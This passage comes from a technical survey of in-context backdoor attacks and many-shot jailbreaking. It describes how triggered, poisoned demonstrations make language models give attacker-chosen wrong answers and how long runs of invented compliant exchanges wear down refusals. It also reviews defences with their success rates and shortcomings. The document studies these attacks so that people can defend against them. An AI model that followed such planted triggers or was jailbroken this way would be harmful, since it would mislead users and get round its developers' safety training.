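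When the trigger is present, the model writes its usual reasoning, adds the planted step and arrives at the wrong answer. Without the trigger, it mostly answers as before. On GSM8K questions without the trigger, GPT-4's accuracy was 90.9% with poisoned demonstrations and 91.2% with clean ones. The attack succeeded on 97.0% of triggered questions. Accuracy without the trigger was less stable in other tests. GPT-3.5's fell from 59.6% to 42.6% on MATH, which would make the attack easier to notice.

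These are the averages over the six tasks, with and without self-consistency voting:

| Model | Accuracy with clean demonstrations | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.9 | 76.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 66.4 | 87.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 97.0 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to the attack. That makes sense if the attack depends on the model noticing a conditional step and carrying it out at the right moment. It also matches the finding that larger models are better at learning new rules from demonstrations. But the evidence is thin, because the study tested only four models, the order of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 is the reverse of what the conclusion predicts, and the researchers chose the share of poisoned demonstrations separately for each model and task.

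Voting over ten sampled answers per question didn't protect the models. The attack success rate was at least as high as with a single answer in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger. The planted step leads most reasoning chains to the same wrong answer, so the vote selects it.

The ASR in the table includes every response that carries out the planted step, even when another mistake changes the final number. A stricter measure includes only responses that give exactly the answer the attacker wanted. This lowers the rate for GPT-4 on GSM8K from 97.0% to 89.0%. The rate for Llama 2 on MATH falls from 82.4% to 5.0%, because Llama 2 rarely solved the original problem. Attackers could therefore disrupt weak models fairly easily, but had difficulty making them give a specific wrong answer.

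To see what the extra step contributed, the researchers asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger. When the prompt contained the full attack, GPT-4 usually described the trigger as a signal to multiply the result. When the prompt had altered answers but no extra step, it wrote that the trigger seemed to have no significant role. Si and colleagues had found a similar effect in classification: adding a one-sentence explanation to each demonstration steered text-davinci-002 towards an unusual feature more effectively than using unambiguous demonstrations did.

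The planted step also makes the attack visible. It appears in both the demonstrations and the model's answer, where a reader may wonder why a total has more than doubled. ICLAttack leaves no such trace in its output, because a classifier returns only a single label.

### Removing or diluting the poison

Filtering, the obvious defence, did little against ICLAttack. Zhao, Jia and colleagues tested five defences on film reviews. The table shows averages over five OPT models for the version of the attack with altered texts.

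| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.25 | 91.69 |
| Deleting words that look out of place | 86.97 | 88.42 |
| Translating into German and back | 93.64 | 88.55 |
| Rewriting the sentence structure | 67.65 | 79.10 |
| Adding a corrective instruction | 94.41 | 90.10 |
| Adding clean demonstrations | 83.67 | 91.95 |

Deleting odd words is meant to remove triggers that are single strange tokens, so it misses a trigger that is an ordinary sentence. Rewriting was the most effective defense, but it lowered accuracy by more than 12 points, and the attack still worked two times in three. Only the clean demonstrations didn't reduce accuracy, but their effect on the ASR varied by model. They lowered it from 85% to 53% on OPT-30B, left it above 99% on OPT-6.7B and slightly raised it on OPT-13B.

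The four-review example suggests why clean demonstrations can fail. An ordinary review with its correct label fits the intended rule and the planted one equally well, so adding dozens of them may not show the model which rule to follow. The prompt lacks a favourable review that contains T and is labelled "Positive". Kandpal and colleagues tested this kind of demonstration against backdoors in their models' weights. They put the trigger into the clean demonstrations without changing the labels. The ASR dropped further with each demonstration they altered, and it dropped more in the smaller models. But this defence requires knowing the trigger, and they found no prompt that worked without it.

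Removing the backdoor was much easier with access to the weights. About 500 steps of further training on ordinary text were enough, compared with 400,000 steps of pretraining. In one model, the ASR fell from 97% to 13% after training on web text and to 6% after training on books, which is the level of a model that never had a backdoor. Wikipedia text worked less well, leaving the ASR at 37% and lowering accuracy by 20 points. None of this helps against poisoned demonstrations, because they are supplied again with each prompt.

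### Choosing clean demonstrations

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, try to choose clean demonstrations that will count against the attack even though the defender doesn't know the trigger. They start from the Bayesian account and assume that the model infers two concepts from a poisoned prompt, the task $\theta_1$ and the attack $\theta_2$. If each concept fully determines the answer, and under some further assumptions, the probability that the attack succeeds is at most

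$$\frac{1}{R + 1}, \qquad R = \frac{p(\theta_1 \mid D)}{p(\theta_2 \mid D)}$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations. $R$ is how strongly they favour the task over the attack. By Bayes' rule it depends on three factors:

$$R \propto \frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)} \cdot \left(\frac{p(y_t \mid \hat{x}, \theta_1)}{p(y_t \mid \hat{x}, \theta_2)}\right)^{m} \cdot \left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \theta_1)}{p(y \mid x, \theta_2)}\right)^{n}$$

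The first factor is the model's prior preference. The second covers the $m$ poisoned demonstrations, in which a triggered input $\hat{x}$ has the attacker's label $y_t$. The third covers the $n$ clean demonstrations. Suppose the prior favours the task by 4 to 1, each of four poisoned demonstrations divides $R$ by 4, and each of four clean ones doubles it. Then $R = 4 \times \frac{1}{256} \times 16 = \frac{1}{4}$, and the bound is 80%. Adding four more clean demonstrations of the same strength raises $R$ to 4 and lowers the bound to 20%.

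A defender can only add to the third factor, and a clean demonstration helps only if the attack concept makes its correct label less likely. Ren and colleagues therefore take half of the added demonstrations from clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones, in the hope that some will contain something like the trigger. The other half are examples whose correct label the model already predicts confidently. In tests on 11 open models and three tasks, they report that this outperformed existing defences by 26.02% on average. It also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *ICLShield* needs a supply of demonstrations known to be clean. A developer who has one may still use suspect demonstrations because the prompt came from a shared template or another program, and they can't tell which of its demonstrations to distrust.

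The theory does not easily explain correctly labelled attacks such as ICLAttack, which usually succeeds. An unfavourable review with a planted sentence and the label "Negative" is about equally likely under both concepts, so the second factor is close to 1 and the poisoned demonstrations should barely change $R$. The prior can't favour the attack either, because the planted sentence had almost no effect when the demonstrations were unaltered. Either the models weigh the demonstrations differently from an ideal Bayesian, or literal copying explains part of the attack's success.

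A related defence also selects helpful demonstrations, but from a broad pool that needn't contain labelled data for the task. *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) reports that this defence reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks on LLaMA3-8B by 32.89% on average.

### Shuffling the reasoning

Xiang and colleagues tested two defences against BadChain, both meant to break the connection between the planted step and the answer. One shuffles the steps within each demonstration, and the other, which is harsher, shuffles all the words of the reasoning. The table shows results for GPT-4. The accuracy figures are for clean demonstrations, because a developer who doesn't know whether a prompt is poisoned would have to shuffle every prompt.

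| Task | ASR: no defence | ASR: steps shuffled | ASR: words shuffled | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: steps shuffled | Accuracy: words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0 | 37.7 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 83.6 | 53.5 |
| MATH | 82.4 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 60.6 | 48.6 |
| Joining last letters | 92.6 | 75.6 | 20.9 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 61.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 99.6 | 63.4 | 5.3 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
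| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 99.1 | 48.7 | 0.7 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 79.0 |

The researchers judge both defences ineffective because they reduce accuracy. That is fair for mathematics, where shuffling the words nearly stops the attack but makes GPT-4 much less useful. It seems too harsh for the two common-sense tasks, where shuffling the words brought the ASR down to about 5% or less and lowered accuracy by under four points. Sprague and colleagues found that chains of thought add little on such questions, so a developer loses little by scrambling them.

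A developer could go further and delete the demonstrations. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, strong models did at least as well on GSM8K with an instruction to reason step by step as with worked examples. For such models, CoT demonstrations on this kind of problem create an attack surface without any benefit. Removing them only works when the model can do the task without them.

### Older models and a powerful attacker

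Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. The commercial models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and even in 2025 *ICLShield* used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The success rates can't be applied to the reasoning models that companies now deploy. These models may reason at length before answering, which gives them a chance to detect a step that makes no sense, and later safety training may have made them less likely to follow odd patterns.

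More recent work on ordinary errors gives some reason to think the weakness remains. Jiao and colleagues found in 2026 that one wrong demonstration could mislead Qwen3 models even in extended thinking mode. Those models were small, but Wang, Liang and colleagues also saw reasoning models copy steps from a demonstration even though the steps didn't apply to the query. Neither team tested a planted trigger, but their results suggest that longer reasoning alone doesn't stop a model from following a bad example.

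A second objection is that these attacks assume too powerful an attacker. Someone who can rewrite the demonstrations and put a trigger in the query could usually add an instruction to give the wrong answer instead. The objection is strong against BadChain, whose attacker controls the whole prompt and leaves a suspicious reasoning step in it. It is weaker against ICLAttack, because its correctly labelled demonstrations might pass a review in which a planted instruction would stand out. A supplier of demonstrations could also poison them months before anyone uses the trigger.

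The objection is much weaker when an outsider can contribute a demonstration but control nothing else, as may happen when a program retrieves demonstrations from a database. But that outsider also has less control than the attackers in these experiments. ICLAttack altered around a third to a half of the demonstrations, usually with the trigger in the best position. Its success rate on film reviews rose steeply with the number of altered demonstrations, and stayed above 90% only when there were more than four. An outsider who gets one text into a large collection can't count on filling four places in a prompt or choosing the order of the demonstrations.

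## Many-shot jailbreaking

A user who writes the whole prompt can fill it with as many poisoned demonstrations as fit. In *many-shot jailbreaking*, the demonstrations are invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the query is one more harmful request. The user hopes that the model will continue the pattern instead of refusing. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured how the attack's effectiveness depends on the number of demonstrations. Other researchers had tried the attack with only a few.

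### From five demonstrations to 256

Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023. They covered three kinds of behaviour. One dataset contained requests that break AI companies' usage policies, in categories such as deception and regulated goods. Another contained yes-or-no questions that reveal personality traits such as psychopathy. The third contained harmless questions, which were answered with insults in the demonstrations. The researchers used a classifier built on Claude 2.0 to decide whether replies to the policy-breaking requests were harmful. It agreed with human labels in about 98% of 2,000 cases.

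Anil and colleagues report that the attack didn't work at all on Claude 2.0 with five demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. On the policy-breaking requests, the share of harmful replies was still rising at the longest prompts they tried, nearly 70,000 tokens. Eliciting insults took fewer demonstrations. About eight made more than half the replies insulting, though exceeding 90% took 256.

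The researchers also gave the psychopathy questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. With about 128 demonstrations, all of these models and Claude 2.0 gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time. A separate group within the team then repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 using its own code and HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attack succeeded more often than any of the other jailbreaks in that benchmark.

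Many-shot jailbreaking would be more useful to an attacker if it could elicit kinds of harmful answers that the demonstrations don't contain. Anil and colleagues tested this by pairing requests about deception with demonstrations from other categories. Demonstrations about discrimination alone had no effect, but a mixture of all the other categories worked as well as demonstrations about deception. For requests in most other categories, mismatched demonstrations worked less well than matching ones but improved as their number grew. The model seems to infer a broad task, such as answering whatever the user asks, only when the demonstrations are varied enough to suggest one.

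The basic attack also required access through an *API*, the interface that lets other programs send text to a model, because the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude websites didn't let users insert invented assistant turns.

### The power law

Besides counting harmful replies, Anil and colleagues tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful answers, which can reveal a trend while such answers are still too rare to count. Averaged over many queries, it followed a *power law* in the number of demonstrations $n$:

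$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-a} + K$$

$C$ sets the level at which the curve starts. The exponent $a$ sets how quickly demonstrations lower the NLL, and $K$ is a floor that the NLL approaches but never goes below. If $K = 0$, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \text{NLL} = \log C - a \log n$$

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Its intercept is $\log C$ and its slope is $-a$.

Some invented values show what the two parameters do. The table converts each NLL back into a probability, $e^{-\text{NLL}}$, with $K = 0$.

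| Demonstrations | $C = 10$, $a = 0.5$ | $C = 20$, $a = 0.5$ | $C = 10$, $a = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 3% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |

With $C = 10$ and $a = 0.5$, a tester who stopped at four demonstrations would see the harmful answer less than once in a hundred tries and might think the model was safe. But the NLL halves with every fourfold increase in demonstrations. Doubling $C$ moves each probability down one row of the table, so the attacker needs four times as many demonstrations for the same result. Halving $a$ instead hinders the attack more as the prompt gets longer. Reaching 8% then takes 256 demonstrations instead of 16, and reaching 54% takes 65,536 instead of 256.

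The formula has no value at $n = 0$, because $n^{-a}$ becomes infinite. The intercept therefore describes a prompt with one demonstration, although Anil and colleagues treat it as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is with none. They also tried replacing $n$ with $1 + n/n_c$, where $n_c$ is an extra parameter. This version has a finite value at zero and fitted short prompts better.

The law also doesn't directly predict the attack success rate (ASR). A yes-or-no answer is a single word, so its NLL gives its probability. A full reply to a policy-breaking request has many tokens, and the total NLL of any one such reply was in the hundreds even in long prompts. The model would almost never write that exact text, but it could still comply most of the time, because a harmful reply can be worded in many other ways. For such requests, a falling NLL shows that the model is becoming more likely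 to comply, but not how often it complies.

### Harmless tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues found the same power law with demonstrations of harmless tasks. They tested the base model of Claude 2.0, before any fine-tuning, on six ordinary datasets, including trivia, common sense and logic puzzles, and measured the NLL of the right answers. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, suggests that the trend is a general property of in-context learning. If so, the attack uses an ability that developers want to keep, and it may be hard to prevent the attack without removing the ability. However, a shared curve is fairly weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because many different processes produce power laws.

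The researchers offer one mechanism that would produce such a curve, based on the work on task vectors. Suppose an attention head takes a vector $v_i$ from each demonstration and passes on the average:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

As $n$ grows, the average settles towards a fixed value $\bar{v}$, and its expected squared distance from that value shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the later layers turn $h_n$ into the probability of a harmful answer through some smooth function $f$, then the expected probability is approximately

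$$f(\bar{v}) + \frac{b}{n}$$

for some constant $b$. The attack therefore approaches its maximum success as a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers left this untested. It can't be the full explanation, because the exponents they measured varied with the size of the model.

In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so each additional demonstration had more effect on them. This matches the earlier finding that larger models are better at learning a new rule from demonstrations, and Anil and colleagues warn that larger models might therefore be more vulnerable to the attack. But their appendix shows that the pattern isn't universal. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, a formula in which size changed only the floor, not the exponent, fitted the results on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It didn't fit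 the results on the psychopathy questions.

### Why training delayed the attack without stopping it

Claude 2.0 and the other models were vulnerable even though their developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. To find out whether more of the same training would help, Anil and colleagues fitted the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, so the harmful answer became less likely when the prompt contained few demonstrations. But they did not reduce the exponent, which determines how quickly adding demonstrations makes that answer more likely.

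They then trained directly against the attack by fine-tuning a model to give a harmless final answer to prompts with up to ten demonstrations, which mixed harmful and harmless questions and answers in every combination. When they tested it with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept had risen again, but the exponent was largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on prompts with up to ten demonstrations had the same result in a smaller Claude 2.0 model.

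The invented numbers show why this is only a temporary defense. To keep the harmful answer's probability below 1%, a developer needs an NLL of at least 4.6. With $a = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, $C$ must be at least $4.6\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the largest number of demonstrations that fits in the context window. This is 74 for 256 demonstrations, 147 for 1,024 and 294 for 4,096. Each time the window becomes four times longer, the developer has to double $C$ to keep the probability below 1%. If $a$ were 0.25, a $C$ of 26 would be enough for 1,024 demonstrations. A floor of $K = 4.6$ would keep the probability below 1% at any length, but the researchers saw no significant change in $K$ during training.

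A higher intercept still helps, because raising $C$ by a factor $r$ multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by $r^{1/a}$, which grows quickly with $r$ when $a$ is small. Anil and colleagues concede that this might be enough to stop the attack on a model with a fixed context window. A developer could also shorten the window, but the model could then no longer handle the long documents and conversations that users bought it for.

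### A Bayesian curve in place of the power law

The power law summarises measurements and doesn't come from a theory of what the model is doing. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived an alternative from the Bayesian account, in which demonstrations are evidence about the task. For two competing tasks, the probability of an answer that fits the demonstrations is

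$$p(n) = \frac{(P^+)^{\kappa n + 1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{\kappa n + 1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{\kappa n}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{\kappa n}\rho^-}$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and its rival. $P^+$ is the probability of such an answer if the model is doing the demonstrated task, and $P^-$ is its probability under the rival task. The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how much evidence the model takes from each demonstration. (The paper calls it $K$, which has nothing to do with the floor in the power law.)

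In a hypothetical jailbreak, the demonstrated task is complying and the rival task is refusing. A harmful answer has probability 0.9 under complying and 0.01 under refusing, and $\kappa = 0.1$. The table compares two values for the prior odds of complying versus refusing.

| Demonstrations | Harmful answer, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Harmful answer, prior odds 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
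| 10 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 52% | 12% |
| 30 | 90% | 89% |

If the harmful task starts out ten times less likely, the attacker needs only about five more demonstrations, and each further tenfold reduction adds another five. Under the power law, by contrast, raising $C$ *multiplies* the number of demonstrations needed. If the Bayesian curve is right, safety training that only lowers the prior gives even less protection than the power law suggests. Enough demonstrations will overcome any prior above zero, so the only lasting remedies are to make demonstrations less informative or to make harmful answers unlikely even when the model has inferred that it should comply.

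Arora and colleagues compared the two laws on small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial dataset that Xie and colleagues built. Both laws fitted the full curves about equally well, but when fitted to only the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian law predicted the rest better, with a relative error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law.

That advantage would help predict a many-shot attack from a few short tests, but the evidence for it from real models is weaker. The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests from HarmBench. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian justification. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers don't claim to have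 shown that language models are Bayesian.

The Bayesian law is still useful for describing what training changes, because its parameters have a meaning. Arora and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning. The tuning had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the posterior rose to its maximum in both versions. The power law had shown the same pattern for Claude 2.0, where training improved the starting point but did not reduce how much the model learned from each demonstration. In the GINC models, light fine-tuning on one of the five concepts likewise changed the priors much more than the models' knowledge of each concept. Training on pairs of better and worse outputs changed that knowledge more, but also damaged the models' knowledge of the concept it was meant to favour.

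### Fine-tuning on longer attacks

Later work did flatten the curve. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, combined two defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was *input sanitisation*, in which the company running the model deletes the special markers for user and assistant turns from anything a user sends, so the invented exchanges no longer look exactly like a real conversation.

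The other defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Many were attacks that contained at least eight demonstrations and ended in an appropriate reply, and the model learned only from that reply. Half of the attacks used the real markers and half did not. The rest were ordinary conversations and some number puzzles, meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified as inappropriate at the longest prompts tested, which had up to 48 demonstrations.

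| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Sanitisation alone stopped the attack on harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this was partly because the model was too weak to follow a conversation without the real markers, so sanitisation might help a larger model less. In Claude 2.0, changing the markers had altered the intercept but left the slope about the same.

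Fine-tuning also changed the slope, which Anil and colleagues had failed to do, and made it practically flat on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the training examples without real markers, because a model trained without these examples didn't generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training attacks may also matter. Anil's team trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, while the newer study trained on up to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers and 65 of insults, then tested on up to 48. The defence carried over to questions from new sources in two of the newer study's test sets, but nobody tested whether it carried over to prompts longer than those in training.

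Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that limit. The model's context window was 8,192 tokens in their setup, and they estimate from the remaining slope on set 1 that the attack would start to work again at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They suggest that training on longer attacks might solve this. If the protection ends near the length of the longest training prompt, a developer would have to train on longer attacks every time the context window grew.

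The results are more reassuring about whether a defence would damage in-context learning. In one test, the model had to infer from up to 64 demonstrations that it should label each digit in a string as odd or even. The fine-tuned model did this as well as the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests and scored almost the same on a test of general conversation (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85). In long harmless conversations, however, judges who saw both models' replies side by side preferred the original. The digit task also resembles the number puzzles in the training data, so a fairer test would use demonstrations that conflict with the model's usual behaviour for a legitimate reason, such as a writer's examples of a rude fictional character.

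### Where in the prompt a defence works

Developers can also add text to the prompt, which requires no retraining. The added text seems to work much better near the end of the prompt than at the start. The table combines results from Anil and colleagues, who tested Claude 2.0 with 205 harmful demonstrations, and from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026).

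| Added text | Position | Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 demonstrations of refusals | Start | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 54% |
| A written warning | Start and end | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 2% |
| One demonstration of a refusal | Start | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| One demonstration of a refusal | Middle | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 42.5% |
| One demonstration of a refusal | End | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |

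Twenty refusals at the start did little to counter 205 harmful demonstrations, while a single refusal at the end nearly stopped the attack on Llama, as recency bias would predict. Anil and colleagues didn't test each copy of their warning separately, so its success may come mostly from the one at the end. They also didn't measure whether the warning made Claude refuse harmless requests, which is an obvious risk of telling a model that the user may be trying to trick it.

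*System prompts*, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation, have the same weakness. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested safety instructions in the system prompt against jailbreaks padded with extra text. The instructions worked fairly well in short prompts, but in long ones the model did worse than with no safety instructions. Small changes to the model's internal activity at every token held up much better. Each attack made a single request, without a series of harmful demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to many-shot jailbreaking. Ackerman and Panickssery had earlier tried to stop the many-shot attack by changing the internal activity of their Llama model, but their changes were either too weak to matter or also disrupted ordinary processing.

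Chen and colleagues call their method SafeEnd. It adds the same short refusal after every query, whether or not the query is harmful. These are their main results for many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench:

| Model | No defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

For comparison, the better of two methods that retrained the model left the ASR at 25.0% on Llama and 14.5% on Qwen. As the attack grew from 32 to 256 harmful demonstrations, SafeEnd kept the ASR at or below 4.2% on Llama and 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model.

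The side effects were small. Llama's average score on seven tests of general ability and long-context work fell from 33.9 to 33.6. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, Llama's rate of wrongful refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. Qwen's rate on another set of harmless questions doubled, though only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The main table gives the undefended rates for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere the paper reports the same 63.5% for Llama at 64 demonstrations and shows Qwen's rate rising from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% at 256. The undefended figures in the table may therefore be each model's highest rate rather than its rate at 32. Chen and colleagues also relied on an automatic judge and didn't test attackers who know about the defence. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the refusal out.

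The two commercial models complied only about 10% of the time even without a defence, and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 12.1% at 256 demonstrations. These results don't fit a simple prediction that larger models will be easier to jailbreak. The models' developers may have raised the intercept enough to outweigh a larger exponent, but success rates alone aren't enough to tell whether that happened. The rates also can't be used as estimates for the models that companies deploy in late 2026, since even Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several releases old.

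### Do harmful demonstrations act as fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues developed SafeEnd by applying the gradient-descent account of in-context learning to jailbreaks. On this account, processing harmful demonstrations is something like temporarily fine-tuning the model on them, so a refusal at the end would act as a training step in the opposite direction.

The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of a harmful query that followed between one and 16 harmful demonstrations. They plotted this activity on two axes chosen to separate ordinary harmful queries from ordinary harmless ones. With one demonstration, the activity lay among the harmful queries. As the number of demonstrations grew, it moved step by step towards the harmless queries, and with 16 it was entirely on their side. The researchers call this *activation drift*. It happened in both Llama-3.1-8B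 and Qwen2.5-7B, and it suggests that the model gradually stops treating the request as one to refuse.

To explain the drift, they ask how a small step of fine-tuning on $N$ harmful demonstrations would move that activity. Let $Z(x)$ be the activity for the query $x$, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ the training loss on demonstration $i$, and $\eta$ the step size. To a first approximation,

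$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

The second gradient gives the weight change that would make the harmful answer more likely, and the first gives the effect of that change on the query's activity. The paper presents this formula as proof that demonstrations move the activity in the same direction as fine-tuning would.

The derivation assumes that reading the demonstrations has the same effect as a gradient step, without showing it. It defines the new activity as what a gradient step would produce, then approximates the result. Chen and colleagues cite Dherin and colleagues' identity for support, but that identity holds even for a network with random weights, so it can't show that the prompt's effect resembles training on harmful data.

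The formula also fails to predict the drift. It divides the sum by $N$, so it gives the *average* push from the demonstrations. If every demonstration pushes equally hard in the same direction, 16 of them move the activity as far as one. The drift would grow with the number of demonstrations only if the step size $\eta$ grew too, and the derivation gives no reason to expect that. A first-order approximation is also reliable only for small changes, and a successful jailbreak makes a large one, from refusal to compliance.

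The paper's explanation of the defence, that the refusal at the end pulls the query's activity back towards the harmful region, has a different problem. In the models tested, a token's activity can't depend on later tokens, so a refusal that comes after the query can't change the query's activity. It can only affect what comes later, including the reply. Recency bias would explain the defence's effect more simply, since the refusal is the last example the model reads before it answers. It would also account for the large differences between the three positions.

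A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on the harmful demonstrations and check whether its activity moves in the same direction as when they are in the prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test. Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuning and demonstrations in the prompt had different effects on ordinary tasks, which gives some reason to doubt that the directions would match.

Some of the drift could also come from the length of the prompt rather than its content. *Constitutional adapters* cites studies in which long harmless text weakened a model's safety training by itself, and the drift plots include no comparison with harmless demonstrations. But length can't fully explain the attack. In Claude 2.0, a long series of demonstrations about discrimination had no effect on requests about deception, while a more varied series did.

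## What safety-trained models infer from mixed demonstrations

In every demonstration in a many-shot jailbreak, the assistant complies with a harmful request. If a model learns only from the compliance and not from the harmfulness of the request, an ordinary conversation full of helpful answers could also weaken its refusals, and a filter for harmful text would not detect it. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated compliance from harmfulness by mixing harmful demonstrations with ones in which the assistant helps with a harmless request.

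### Three hypotheses

Let $N_h$ be the number of harmful demonstrations, $N_b$ the number of benign ones, and $P$ the probability that the model complies with a harmful query that follows them.

| Hypothesis | Formula | What the model picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | $P = f(N_b + N_h)$ | The assistant complies, whatever the request |
| Harmful count | $P = f(N_h)$ | The assistant complies with harmful requests. Harmless demonstrations add nothing, because the model would have answered those requests anyway |
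| Joint count | $P = f(N_b, N_h)$ | Both kinds matter, but not equally |

The joint-count hypothesis has two versions. In *amplification*, harmless demonstrations also raise harmful compliance, and in *dilution* they lower it.

The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B, all trained to follow instructions. The researchers presented up to 128 demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation, with the harmless ones first. They ran each of 1,404 harmful queries from three public test sets with two random samplings of demonstrations, which gave 2,808 replies per condition. A classifier identified the refusals, and every other reply counted as compliance, even if it was useless.

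The first test kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and raised the harmful share from 0 to 100%. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and the differences were statistically significant at every total from 4 to 128. This suggests that compliance depends on more than the total number of demonstrations.

Dai and Patel also reject the total-count hypothesis for GPT-OSS-20B, but that result depends on the choice of harmless demonstrations. The differences were significant at four of the six totals when the harmless demonstrations were general chat requests, but at none when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, with similar phrasing and length. The rewrites make the fairer comparison, so it isn't clear that GPT-OSS-20B distinguished harmful demonstrations from harmless ones.

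### Harmless demonstrations can lower compliance

The second test kept the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. The researchers fitted the results with a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of compliance. If $\beta_2$ is zero, only harmful demonstrations matter. If it is positive, harmless demonstrations raise the odds (amplification), and if it is negative, they lower them (dilution). Adding $N_b$ harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds by $(N_b + 1)^{\beta_2}$, and the fourth column of the table gives this factor for $N_b = 31$.

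| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 | Dilution |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.96 | No significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 | Slight amplification |

If Gemma were complying half the time, 31 harmless demonstrations would lower its compliance rate to about one third. In Llama, harmless demonstrations could more than cancel the effect of harmful ones. With 48 harmless demonstrations followed by 16 harmful ones, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations.

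Dai and Patel suggest that harmless demonstrations lead these models to infer a "helpful and harmless" assistant, who would refuse the query. The Bayesian account can accommodate this only by assuming that harmless requests are more typical of conversations with an ordinary assistant, which refuses harmful requests, than with one that never refuses. Both would answer a harmless request, so the answers favour neither. Prompt length is another possible cause, since the researchers didn't compare the harmless demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length. But in the studies of long harmless text mentioned earlier, extra length weakened safety training, which is the opposite of dilution.

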